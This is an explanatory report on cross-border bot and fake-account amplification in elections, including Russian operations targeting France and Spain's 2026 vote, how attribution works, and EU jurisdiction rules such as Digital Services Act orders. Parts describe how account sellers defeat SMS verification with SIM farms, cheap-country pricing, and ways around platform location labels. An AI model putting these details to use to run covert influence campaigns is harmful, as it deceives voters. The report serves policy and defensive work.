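# Cross-border amplification and jurisdictional gaps in governing automated speech

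## How amplification crosses borders, and what jurisdiction means

Cross-border amplification means making a message reach more people in another country, or look more popular there, than it otherwise would. People do this by posting, sharing or liking in bulk, usually from accounts under false names. Much of this activity is automated speech, meaning posts, replies, shares or messages that software produces or sends without a person deciding on each one, but hired workers can also amplify messages by hand. Elections attract such campaigns because a few weeks of attention may matter a good deal and a country cannot easily repeat a vote.

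Governments find cross-border amplification hard to police because the people who run a campaign may be in one country, the company that carries their posts in another, and the voters who read them in a third. The country whose voters the campaign addresses, called the target state, can forbid the campaign, but its police and regulators normally have no power outside its own territory.

### False content, bots and amplification

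False content, automated accounts and amplification can each occur without the others, though public discussion of these campaigns tends to conflate them. A bot, an online account whose actions are wholly or mostly automated, may only post train delays, and a message that reaches its audience because bots amplified it can still be true.

In the autumn of 2023, stencilled Stars of David appeared on walls in Paris and its suburbs. Viginum, the French state agency that looks for foreign interference in online debate, found that 1,095 bots had published 2,589 posts about the stars on X in under two weeks, according to PBS's *France blames Russia for an online effort to whip up controversy*. That is fewer than three posts per bot, so a search only for unusually busy accounts would probably have missed them. The French Foreign Ministry's *Russian Disinformation* (2024), a press kit, blamed Russia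 for "artificially amplifying" the graffiti. French intelligence also concluded that the FSB, Russia's security service, had ordered the painting itself, according to the Associated Press' *Russian-linked cybercampaigns put bull's-eye on France's Olympics and elections*. If so, Russia both arranged the graffiti and amplified it. Even then, a law against false statements would have been a poor tool, because a photograph of the graffiti is accurate.

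People also spread false stories by hand, without software, out of conviction or for amusement. A witness before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, described manipulation by authentic accounts that used no means of amplification. Software that looks for fake accounts would not detect this. Before the Africa Forward summit in Nairobi, French officials had noticed insinuations about France's intentions spreading through such accounts, particularly in English-speaking African countries.

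Platforms mostly police conduct rather than the truth of posts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports Facebook's explanation that content "isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation, because operators reuse genuine posts to build a following and genuine users share memes that operators made. Coordination alone is also an unreliable signal. The same article quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who points out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post together. If ten thousand party members share one video at noon under their own names, they are amplifying it, but most people would consider that ordinary politics.

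Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, addresses deception about who is speaking. It defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a sophisticated operation in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or to look authentic. The rule applies whatever the content or ideology. Meta calls such an operation foreign interference when its operators are in a different country from the audience. An older version of the policy applied that label to networks acting on behalf of a foreign actor. Under the current version, a network run by an agency inside the target state for a foreign government doesn't get the label, although it still breaks the general rule. "Foreign interference" in a Meta report therefore indicates where the operators were, which may not be where the money came from.

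### The parties to a campaign

A client pays for an amplification campaign and sets its aim, and an operator runs it day to day. Someone sells accounts to the operator, a platform carries the posts, a hosting company rents out the servers that run the software, and voters read the posts. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and small campaigns may have no outside client.

Client and operator are often separate even when they share a country. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) describes internal documents from a related Russian operation called Doppelgänger. A senior official in the Russian presidential administration helped initiate it, and a contractor, the Agency for Social Design, did the work. Operators can be much further from the voters they target. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior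 From Israel* (May 2019), Gleicher announced that Facebook had taken down 265 accounts, pages, groups and events. The network's operators worked from Israel and posed as locals, including local news organisations, in Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia.

Account sellers get less attention than account operators, though mass fake accounts depend on them. To open an account, a user normally has to receive a code by text message, which is meant to show that a person with a phone is there. Sellers defeat this check with SIM farms, banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes, and they can also route a customer's traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports that one verification cost an average of about $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for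 X and $0.11 for TikTok over a year of monitoring.

Geography affects these prices in a way that helps investigators. Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as local has to buy local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country works just as well in another. The rise is consistent with a surge of demand from influence operations, but it is only indirect evidence because the price does not identify the buyer.

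In an October 2025 raid, police acting mainly in Latvia seized 1,200 SIM devices holding 40,000 active cards. CyberScoop reported that the service behind them had supplied telephone numbers to people in more than 80 countries. This was a fraud case unrelated to elections, but an election operator needs the same product, an account that hides its owner's identity and location. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) records that the arrests and seizures required authorities from Austria, Estonia and Latvia.

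An official learns less from the location of a campaign's servers than from the location of any other party to it. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese lawyers, points out that cloud services can split one task among machines in several countries, and that anyone who wants a lenient legal system can move the data there. The country where a server stands may have no real interest in what passes through it.

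### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. Lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct, and jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases about that conduct. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook for judges, defines jurisdiction to enforce as the ability to "induce or compel compliance" or to punish noncompliance.

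A state's power to apply its laws to acts abroad extends further than its power to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court. The court held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad, but that a state may not exercise power "in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule permitting it.

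Only the restriction on enforcement has kept its full force. States have come to accept that they need a legal basis, usually described as a "genuine connection" to the conduct, before they regulate what foreigners do elsewhere. Van Benthem and colleagues infer this from the way governments justify their own claims and protest at excessive ones, though nobody has defined the connection precisely. The rule on enforcement is much less disputed. To enforce its law in another state, a state needs that state's consent, or a treaty or custom that stands in for it. Ryngaert warns in *International jurisdiction law* that a rule about conduct abroad may go unenforced unless other states cooperate. Data is the main unsettled area. A growing number of states order internet companies to hand over records stored abroad, and Ryngaert regards the legality of those orders as an open question.

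Some lawyers do not treat adjudication as a separate category of jurisdiction. Van Benthem and colleagues count what courts do as part of prescribing or enforcing. The distinction is still useful to an election official, because a court may be able to hear a case against an absent operator and give a judgment that may have no effect in the operator's country.

A state can forbid conduct abroad that it has no power to stop there, as Singapore's drug laws show. Since 1998 it has been an offence for Singapore's citizens and permanent residents to take illegal drugs anywhere in the world. The penalty is one to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both, according to the Central Narcotics Bureau's *Misuse of Drugs Act (MDA)*. A Singaporean who smokes cannabis in Amsterdam has therefore broken Singapore's law, but Singaporean officers may not enter the café to prevent it. The state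 has to wait until the traveller comes home. The government aims to deter residents from going overseas to feed an addiction, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Rationale of Applying Extra-Territorial Reach* (2023). The law can deter people who intend to return, but an operator has much less to fear if they have never visited the target state and don't plan to.

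Companies are in a similar position, except that a state can seize their assets within its borders even if nobody travels there. Ofcom, the British regulator of online safety, supervises more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside the United Kingdom, and can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) describes collection as fairly simple when a company has British assets, because a court can send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise, Ofcom has to find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. The forum 4chan has refused to pay £520,000 in fines, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site within the United Kingdom,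 but only while the site is still breaching its safety duties; an unpaid fine is not enough. Neither Ofcom nor the British courts can shut a site down worldwide.

### An invented case

In an invented case, an operator in country B buys 3,000 accounts from a seller in country A. The accounts are on a platform with its EU base in Ireland and its parent company in the United States. They post to voters in an EU member state where campaigning must stop at midnight before polling day. Software writes and sends most of the posts, and a few employees answer people who reply. Some posts repeat true reports about a candidate, and others are false. The accounts keep posting after midnight. Nobody in the target state yet knows who paid or where the servers are.

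At Cambridge's average prices, the operator would pay about $240 to verify the accounts on Facebook, or $300 on X. When the Cambridge researchers tried to open fake American accounts on Facebook, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the operator chose the worse provider and paid for every failure, the Facebook bill would still be about $1,100. Staff and software would cost extra, but the price of the accounts is unlikely to deter anyone.

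The target state has a good claim to make rules because the voters and the vote are on its territory. Its courts may be able to hear a case against the operator, but it cannot arrest anyone in A or B. Ireland can compel the platform's European company and the United States can compel the parent, but neither country is holding the election. The platform is also the only party with a known address inside the EU, which is why so much of the law concentrates on platforms.

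The tools an election official can personally use depend on the country. Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller (2025), in *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*, found that election authorities across the EU are taking on more digital duties while their legal mandates and resources vary widely. Often the official collects evidence and passes it to a regulator, prosecutor or court with the power to act.

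| Tool | Whom it binds | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services | Platforms, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Before and during the vote, through duties to reduce risks to elections; after it, through investigations and fines |
| Election silence rules, which ban campaigning or the publication of polls or results for a set time | Depending on the country, candidates, parties, media or anyone who campaigns | During the silence period, with penalties afterwards |
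| Bot disclosure laws such as California's, which require automated accounts to reveal that they are not human | Whoever runs the bot; under some laws, also the maker of the AI system | Before and during the vote, with penalties afterwards |
| Criminal law and sanctions | Operators, clients and sellers of accounts | Mostly after the vote |
| Asset seizure and blocking orders against a platform that refuses to comply | The platform's local assets; internet providers inside the state | Before, during or after the vote, once a court agrees |
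| Annulment, which Romania used in 2024 | The state's own election authorities and candidates | After voting, or between rounds |

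## Finding out who is amplifying and from where

Each tool in that table requires proof of different facts. A platform can act once someone shows it that a group of accounts breaks its rules. A bot disclosure law applies only if software runs the accounts, and a prosecutor needs the name of a person or an organisation. An official therefore has to find out, roughly in order, whether something unusual is happening, whether the accounts act together, whether software runs them, who operates them and from where, and how many voters saw the result. Identifying who is responsible for a campaign is called attribution. The evidence usually gets thinner at each step, and platforms and intelligence services hold much of the best evidence.

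Spain's general election of 29 November 2026 is a useful case for following these steps. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called it on 5 October. On 11 November Antibot4Navalny, which The New Arab describes as an anonymous volunteer group, announced that a pro-Russian operation known as Matryoshka had turned to Spain.

### Noticing the pattern

Matryoshka is unusually easy to notice because its operators alert fact-checkers to its fakes. They post false news reports with real media branding on X, then write to journalists to ask whether the reports are true. In its technical report *Matriochka* (2024), the French agency VIGINUM counted more than 500 X accounts that the operators had approached since September 2023. Most belonged to media outlets, fact-checking teams and their staff. VIGINUM thinks the aim is probably to discredit these organisations while promoting content that serves Russia.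 The New Arab found two cases in which the campaign had disrupted fact-checkers' work. An official who issues a public warning about every new video may be giving the operators the attention they want.

In the Spanish campaign, according to The Insider, a video in the style of *El País* blamed the housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine. Another used the branding of the news agency AFP and claimed, without a source, that 71% of Europeans do not believe elections can improve their situation. Others attributed opinions to real economists, with Jordi Galí supposedly wanting Catalonia to become independent and Xavier Sala-i-Martin wanting Spain to leave the EU. Maldita.es' *La operación rusa ‘Matrioska’ lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026), an article by Spanish fact-checkers, lists the three themes that Antibot4Navalny identified: the election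 is pointless, Spain should leave the EU and stop paying for Ukraine, and European states should break up. None of these is an appeal to vote for a party, so a law that regulates campaigning for candidates might miss them.

Outside observers see only public posts, and what they find tends to depend on what they look for. A group that specialises in Russian networks will mostly report Russian networks, so an official can't use its findings to estimate how much amplification came from elsewhere, including from inside Spain. Platform staff can also examine login records, registration details and posts that users have deleted.

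### Showing that accounts act together

The evidence for coordination is mostly behavioural. In the operations that VIGINUM analysed, two or three accounts posted a fake item within minutes of one another. About half an hour later, a few other accounts began sharing it in replies to the chosen targets, about 45 seconds apart on average, for several hours. The same accounts swapped roles in later operations. They seemed to approach the targets within each country in the same order, which suggests that the operators worked from a list. VIGINUM counted at least 90 such operations.

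Genuine supporters also post together, so timing and matching text are weak evidence on their own. VIGINUM's case is stronger because ordinary supporters have little reason to contact the same newsrooms in the same order, month after month, from accounts with no followers.

Shared content can also mislead an investigator about how many operators there are. VIGINUM traced nearly all the fake items to Russian-language Telegram channels that had published them before they reached X. Three of those channels often copied the same text, yet they appeared to have different administrators and editorial lines. The agency hypothesizes that someone else made the material and had the channels distribute it, possibly for payment.

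Impersonation is easier to establish than coordination, because an investigator can ask the party or candidate whether an account is theirs. *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), by the non-profit Democracy Reporting International, describes 735 TikTok accounts that posed as parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them, or about 580, after the organisation reported them. The organisation's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a yearly report on its work under an EU code, lists 482 accounts that it flagged in Germany, Romania and Poland in 2025, of which TikTok removed 394, or about 82%.

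TikTok's removals provide some corroboration, since its reviewers can see data that outsiders can't. But they don't show that the accounts worked together or that anyone abroad ran them, because a devoted supporter or someone building up an account to sell could also impersonate a candidate. Democracy Reporting International itself warns against overestimating coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which it considers a persistent threat but limited in quantity.

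### Showing that software runs the accounts

In 2024, VIGINUM concluded that people probably ran the Matryoshka accounts by hand, although The Insider and many others call Matryoshka a bot network. VIGINUM based this on the intervals between posts and on mistakes that a program would be unlikely to make. For example, one account posted text meant for another, and the operators sent a request to a user called "lobs", whom they had probably confused with the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*.

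If people still run the accounts, a law that requires bots to identify themselves may not cover Matryoshka. The operators may have automated their work since 2024, but "bot" may also just be the usual word for a fake account. An official who intends to use such a law should ask whoever supplied the evidence whether "bot" means an automated account or any fake one.

Researchers look for automation in posting volume, regularity and hours of activity. These signs can produce both false positives and false negatives. A campaign office that schedules its posts looks automated, and employees working in shifts can keep an account busy all night. Software that uses generative AI can now vary its wording. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the University of Cambridge researchers who track the price of fake accounts, says that bots can now tailor messages to the accounts they address. The signs are even less reliable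 for campaigns run by AI agents, which choose their own actions. The best evidence is the platform's record of whether a post came from a person using the app or from a program connected to the service.

An operator's purchase of accounts is good evidence of deception, but it doesn't prove automation, because a buyer can run the accounts by hand. VIGINUM found that the operators seemed to have bought most of the accounts they used between September 2023 and February 2024 from a specialised company. Some accounts had displayed the name of a seller, WebMasterMarket, only weeks before they joined the campaign.

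### Locating the operator

A platform knows the phone number or email address used to open an account and the internet addresses that have connected to it, but any of these can point to the wrong country. An operator can buy a foreign phone number or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer in another country so that the user appears to be there.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* by Cambridge researchers in 2025, introduced an index of text-message verification prices that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. At these prices,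 3,000 Japanese verifications would cost almost $15,000 and 3,000 British ones $300. An operator who does not care where an account appears to come from will choose a cheap country, so a British number is poor evidence of a British operator.

Telegram and WhatsApp are the exception because operators there need local phone numbers. An official could treat a rise in local prices before a vote as an early warning.

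By December 2025, X had begun to show users an account's country of origin. The Cambridge team recommended such labels to other platforms, but warned that many of the sellers they studied also offer ways to get around the labels. A label that matches an account's stated location is therefore weak evidence that the location is real, but a mismatch gives an investigator a reason to look further. For example, an account presented as belonging to a nurse in Seville might carry the label of a distant country. Even then, the nurse may have emigrated or may use a VPN for privacy.

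Server location is no better a guide to an operation's origin. In 2024 the German newsroom Correctiv investigated the infrastructure of Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that clones the websites of Western media. *Inside Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024) reported that European companies were part of that infrastructure even after the EU and the United States had imposed sanctions. Tracing the servers alone would have led to the EU. The finding was still useful because European authorities can give orders to European companies.

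Sometimes the speakers are local and only the amplification is foreign. The Pravda network republishes other people's posts on websites in many languages. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 of its sites, which produce nothing original and relay pro-Russian material in bulk. On the eve of the Spanish vote, Maldita.es' *Más de 100 contenidos llevan la palabra "fraude" o "pucherazo"* (2026) reported 102 items on the network's Spanish-language pages that used one of those words, which both mean election fraud here. The items came from 23 Telegram channels, two of which supplied 45% of them.

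One item spread by a foreign network repeated a complaint by the spokeswoman for Vox, a far-right party, in the Balearic parliament. She had received an electoral card for her husband, who had been dead for 15 years. Maldita.es explained that having the card does not let anyone vote in another person's name, because voters have to identify themselves. A rule against foreign speech would not cover the complaint she made as a Spanish politician, and a rule against falsehood might not cover her statement that the card arrived, since that was true. Democracy Reporting International finds that domestic manipulation and foreign interference increasingly converge in this way, which makes attribution harder.

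### How sure an attribution has to be

VIGINUM classifies a campaign as foreign digital interference only if it meets four tests. The content must be spread deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means; it must be plainly inaccurate or misleading; a foreign actor must be directly or indirectly involved; and the campaign must harm the fundamental interests of the nation. The agency decided that Matryoshka met all four, although it had no technical evidence connecting the operation to whoever had made the content. Showing that a foreign actor was directly or indirectly involved takes much less evidence than naming a government department.

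The Spanish campaign appears to be Russian because it uses the method that VIGINUM described in 2024 and its messages favour an end to sanctions on Russia. The Insider also compares it with internal documents from the Agency for Social Design, the contractor that ran Doppelgänger. Those documents include instructions for making fake reports in the names of Western media and for exploiting genuine social problems, and the Spanish videos do both. A Russian operator is by far the most likely explanation, but this remains an inference, because a motive does not identify an author and anyone can copy a published method. Specialists also disagree about which operation Matryoshka belongs to. The security firm Sekoia treated it as a Doppelgänger campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia’s DoppelGänger Campaign Manipulates Social Media*, whereas VIGINUM describes it as a separate operation.

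The evidence on Doppelgänger itself is much stronger. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, drew on hacked correspondence between the Russian presidential administration and the agency's staff. One assignment, from early June 2024, was for an operative to produce material discrediting the Paris Olympics, such as guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. A folder intended for the presidential administration contained press coverage of the group's work. The files identify the client and the contractor and include orders, which no study of public posts could supply.

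Leaked files need care too. A court would want to know who obtained them and whether anyone had altered them, and a contractor has every reason to impress its client. The folder contained reports on the Stars of David in Paris. Lyndell attributes the graffiti to Doppelgänger, whereas French intelligence blamed the FSB. They can both be right if one body arranged the painting and another publicised it. According to a dossier on Doppelgänger by the research group EU DisinfoLab, VIGINUM linked the bots that spread the pictures to RRN, a website whose Russian origin France had already exposed. A press cutting in the agency's folder proves, on its own, only that the agency wanted the presidential administration to see it.

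The proof needed depends on how it will be used. A platform may remove accounts for deception without knowing who owns them. A government can accuse another government on the basis of secret intelligence, but the public has to take the accusation on trust. Criminal courts need admissible evidence against a particular defendant. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has tried to make such judgments more consistent by testing an attribution framework on real Russian campaigns. The framework's intended settings include EU sanctions and the Digital Services Act. Most of the data came from a Ukrainian government centre, which gave the NATO centre unusual access but is a party to the war.

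### Estimating reach and effect

Most published figures count accounts or posts, so they measure an operator's effort. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found about 300 Matryoshka accounts in the second quarter of 2025 and concluded that the operation was losing impact, according to Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media*. In the Spanish case, X had suspended some of the accounts and some of the posts had disappeared by the day Maldita.es published its article.

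Views are a better measure in principle, but they can be bought. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. An operator might buy them to push a post up the platform's rankings, or just to have something to report to the client. Only the platform can tell fake views from real ones, and even it will miss some.

The fraud stories in Spain illustrate the gap between output and audience. *Pravda difundió 102 mensajes de fraude electoral por el 29N* (Elia, 2026), published the day after the vote, gave the same count of 102 that Maldita.es had given on the eve. According to Maldita.es, 42% of the items appeared between 16 and 27 November, or between three and four a day, up from about 1.4 a day in the previous six weeks. Although the increase looks like a push before polling day, Democracy Reporting International found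 that online activity also rose as the vote approached in ordinary campaigns. More posts do not guarantee more attention, either. In Poland's 2025 presidential election, the most active candidate on social media, Szymon Hołownia, attracted comparatively little engagement per post.

A campaign can reach far more people when a well-known person repeats its material. In late 2023 *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a Russian newspaper, published a false story about a yacht belonging to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Within weeks two Republican senators, Thom Tillis and JD Vance, had referred to it, and the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it on X. Lyndell still judges that the Doppelgänger team has had more failures than successes. The few striking cases get more attention because a contractor would show them to its client and journalists remember them.

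None of these measures establishes that anyone voted differently. To show that, researchers would need exposure data from the platform so they could compare voters who saw the posts with similar voters who did not. Even then the comparison would be difficult, because people who see messages for or against a party often already agree with them. In the Spanish case, the fraud stories might have lowered trust in the vote count without changing any votes, and counting posts can't detect that either. This lack of evidence matters most when a court is asked to cancel an election, as in Romania in 2024.

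### Who does this work

France's VIGINUM is one of the most developed public bodies for this work, and it publishes technical reports that others can check. In its work on Storm-1516, another Russian operation, it identified at least 20 operations aimed at elections, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*. EU DisinfoLab reports that France's strategy for 2026–2030 strengthens the agency further. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks foreign information manipulation and classes the Pravda network as part of the infrastructure for it.

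The public findings on Matryoshka in Spain came from volunteers, fact-checkers and journalists. These groups can publish quickly, but they depend on platforms for data. Democracy Reporting International complains of restrictive terms, long delays and incomplete access, even though the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to publicly available data. It sued X in Berlin for data on Germany's February 2025 election, but it could not announce until May, after the vote, that the court had recognised this right. In early 2026, before Hungary's April election, a Berlin court ordered X to give the organisation data about that vote. The first case also established that researchers can sue outside the country where the platform has its headquarters.

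## Deciding which country's law can reach whom

When a Berlin court ordered X, a company in Ireland, to give researchers data on Hungary's 2026 election, the judges first had to decide that they had authority over the company. An election official has to decide whether the state has authority over each participant in a campaign, and a state with a strong claim over one may have almost none over another.

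### Grounds for claiming authority

The most obvious ground for jurisdiction is the place where someone acted. If an employee writes a post in country B, no other state will object to B regulating it, though B may not want to. The place is harder to identify when software writes the posts, because the programmer, the rented server and the manager who chose the audience may be in different countries.

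A state can also claim authority over conduct elsewhere because the harm occurs on its territory. Lawyers call this the effects test. Read loosely, it would let almost every state regulate almost every public post, since people can read the post anywhere. Many laws therefore use the narrower test of whether the speaker or the company targeted that state's public.

The agreed text of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) lists signs that a company may be targeting a member state, such as using the local language or currency, appearing in the national app store, advertising locally or offering customer service in the local language. A company does not have a "substantial connection" to the EU merely because people there can open its website. The list covers online services and not the people who post on them, but an official can reason about an operator in a similar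 way. Posts in Spanish could be meant for Spain, Mexico or Argentina, so the language alone proves little. Posts in Spanish that imitate *El País* and call the coming Spanish election pointless are hard to explain as anything except an attempt to reach voters in Spain. The case would be stronger if the operator had also bought Spanish phone numbers for its WhatsApp accounts.

Finally, a state has authority over companies that are based in its territory or have a subsidiary or legal representative there. This ground matters most in practice because a company with an office in the country usually has staff and money there.

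The table applies these tests to the invented case, in which an operator in B runs 3,000 accounts bought from a seller in A.

| Party | Target state's claim to apply its law | Who can compel the party |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in B | Strong, because it aimed the posts at the state's voters | B |
| Account seller in A | Weak, unless it knew what the accounts were for | A |
| Client, still unknown | Strong, if evidence shows that it ordered the campaign | The state where it lives or keeps its assets |
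| Platform's Irish company | Strong for particular illegal posts; EU law restricts broader duties | The European Commission and Ireland; the target state, for particular posts |
| Platform's American parent | Weaker, if the Irish company provides the service in the EU | The United States |
| Hosting company | Weak, because it may not know what its servers are doing | The state where it does business |
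| Voters who share the posts | Full, because they are on its territory | The target state |

A seller of Facebook accounts can plausibly deny knowing which voters its customer wants to reach, but this would be harder for someone who supplied local phone numbers for Telegram accounts a few weeks before the vote.

Voters who share the posts are the only people in the table whom the target state can reach without help. A ban on amplification that ignored who started the campaign would therefore tend to produce cases against these voters, many of whom will have shared a post simply because they agreed with it.

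### How the EU divides supervision

Inside the EU, the country-of-origin principle, which comes from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, limits what the target state can demand of a platform. An online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is based, so that it can operate across the EU without having to meet different rules in each country.

In 2021 Austria passed a law requiring platforms, domestic and foreign, to set up procedures for reporting illegal content, with fines of up to €10 million. The Irish companies of Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it. According to *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court ruled that a member state may not impose "general and abstract" duties on a whole category of services that includes providers based in other member states. Austria's law would have encroached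 on Ireland's powers. A state may still take measures in specific cases, on grounds such as public policy or public security, but it must notify the Commission and the service's home state.

By this reasoning, a law requiring every platform to switch off its list of trending topics on polling day would probably fail against a platform based in Ireland. An order to one platform about one campaign would have a better chance.

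In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the exception in *Information society services* (2026), which covers two French rules. One requires pornographic websites to check their users' ages, and the other bans services from rebroadcasting information about certain roadside checks. Two Czech companies had challenged the age checks. France may apply such rules to companies in other member states, but it must first ask the home state to act and must notify both that state and the Commission, according to The Star's *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026). Urgent cases are exempt from these steps. A campaign that appears a week before a vote would seem to qualify as urgent, although the French dispute concerned the protection of children, so an election authority would have to argue by analogy.

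The Digital Services Act did not abolish the country-of-origin principle, as Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the court on the Austrian case, noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2023). The Act also discourages member states from adding national requirements on matters it already covers.

The Act divides supervision between national regulators and the European Commission. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator with overall responsibility for the Act in that country. The coordinator in a platform's home state supervises whether the platform meets its ordinary duties. Only the Commission enforces the additional duties of very large online platforms, including the duty to reduce systemic risks to elections. It can also enforce these platforms' ordinary duties, and the home state may do so only where the Commission hasn't opened proceedings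 for the same infringement. Most very large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of the national work falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

The target state's coordinator can ask the home coordinator to investigate. The home coordinator must reply within two months. If it doesn't, or if the board of national coordinators disagrees with its answer, the board can refer the matter to the Commission, which has two months to assess it. The Commission can then request a review, and the home coordinator has another two months to report what it has done. If everyone used the full time allowed, the procedure would take at least six months. Spain's prime minister called the 2026 election 55 days before the vote, so even the first deadline would have fallen after polling day. The target state can suggest interim measures in its request, and the home coordinator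 may act sooner, but the home coordinator has no duty to finish before an election.

A company with no base in the EU must appoint a legal representative in one of the member states where it offers its service. Authorities can send decisions to the representative and hold it liable if the company breaks the Act. The state where the representative is based supervises the company. If the company appoints nobody, every member state can act against it, but only one may pursue any given infringement.

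This gives the target state more formal authority over a defiant foreign forum than over Facebook. But a forum that ignores the duty to appoint a representative is unlikely to keep any money in the EU, so a fine against it may go unpaid, as Ofcom's fines against 4chan have.

### Orders against particular posts

An official can avoid much of this procedure by asking for action on particular posts. Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, a court or public authority in one member state can send an order about specific illegal content straight to a platform in another. It doesn't need to ask Ireland or notify the Commission first. The drafters reasoned that an order about individual items does not, in principle, restrict a company's freedom to offer its service across borders.

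Both the power to issue these orders and the rule that makes the content illegal have to come from national law or another EU law, not from Article 9. The Act therefore does not give an election commission the authority to order removals if it has none at home.

The Act does set minimum conditions for such an order:

- It must cite the legal basis and explain which provision the content breaks.
- It must identify the issuing authority and tell the platform and the user how to appeal.
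- It must give enough information to find the content, such as exact web addresses.
- It must extend no further geographically than its purpose strictly requires.
- It must reach the platform's official contact point in a language the platform accepts, or with a translation of the main parts.

The platform must then tell the authority, without undue delay, whether and when it acted. The duty to remove the post is separate and comes from the law behind the order. If the platform refuses, the issuing state must enforce the order under its own law.

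In the invented case, the requirement to identify each item is a serious burden. If the 3,000 accounts each published ten posts, the authority would have to list 30,000 items and explain why each was illegal. The true reports about a candidate might be lawful until midnight before polling day, when a national ban on campaigning could make them unlawful. An order against whole accounts would be shorter but would also remove lawful posts. The authority also cannot tell the platform to search for everything similar as a general practice, because the Act prohibits general monitoring duties.

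Article 10 sets conditions for a second type of order, which requires a platform to give information about particular users. An official could use one to request the registration details of a named account, if national law allows it. The platform only has to supply data it already holds. A request for details of everyone who shared a video would fall outside Article 10, so the authority needs a list of suspect accounts first.

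### Removal in one country or everywhere

A platform can obey an order by geoblocking a post, hiding it only from users in one country, or by deleting it worldwide. Under the recitals of the Digital Services Act, the explanatory passages before its articles, a cross-border order should in principle take effect only in the state that issued it, which favours geoblocking. The recitals allow a wider scope if the content breaks EU law directly, or if the rights at stake require it and the authority has taken account of other countries' interests.

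Even before the Act, EU law did not rule out worldwide removal orders. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a Green politician in Austria, sued Facebook over defamatory comments about her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law (*EU law does not preclude a host provider*, 2019). The Austrian Supreme Court then ordered Facebook to delete the comments globally, according to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court confirms worldwide removal of defamatory comments on Facebook*.

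A week before the Facebook ruling, the same EU court decided *Google v CNIL*, a dispute between Google and France's data protection authority. According to the newspaper Dawn, the court concluded that Google did not have to apply the "right to be forgotten" outside the EU. This right lets people have certain search results about themselves removed. The two judgments are compatible because *Google v CNIL* concerned what EU law requires of a company, while the Facebook ruling concerned what it permits a national court to order.

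The Facebook ruling also lets a court order the removal of comments identical to one it has found illegal and, in some circumstances, of equivalent comments. That would help against a campaign whose accounts paste the same text.

During an election, voters can get around geoblocking with a VPN, and citizens who vote from abroad will still see the blocked posts. Worldwide removal would deal with both problems, but a state that claims this power can hardly object when others claim it too.

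Turkey shows how much content such a power could affect. Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression, Columbia University* (2026) gives figures from İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association, for September 2026. Blocking orders affected at least 1,270 X accounts with 35 million followers in total, and X complied with at least 90% of the orders. The authorities targeted LGBTIQ+ groups and activists or cited vague grounds of national security and public order. Turkish courts have also blocked accounts belonging to journalists, academics and İFÖD itself. Where X hides an account only in Turkey, people elsewhere can still read it, but if every national order applied worldwide, a Turkish court could block it for everyone.

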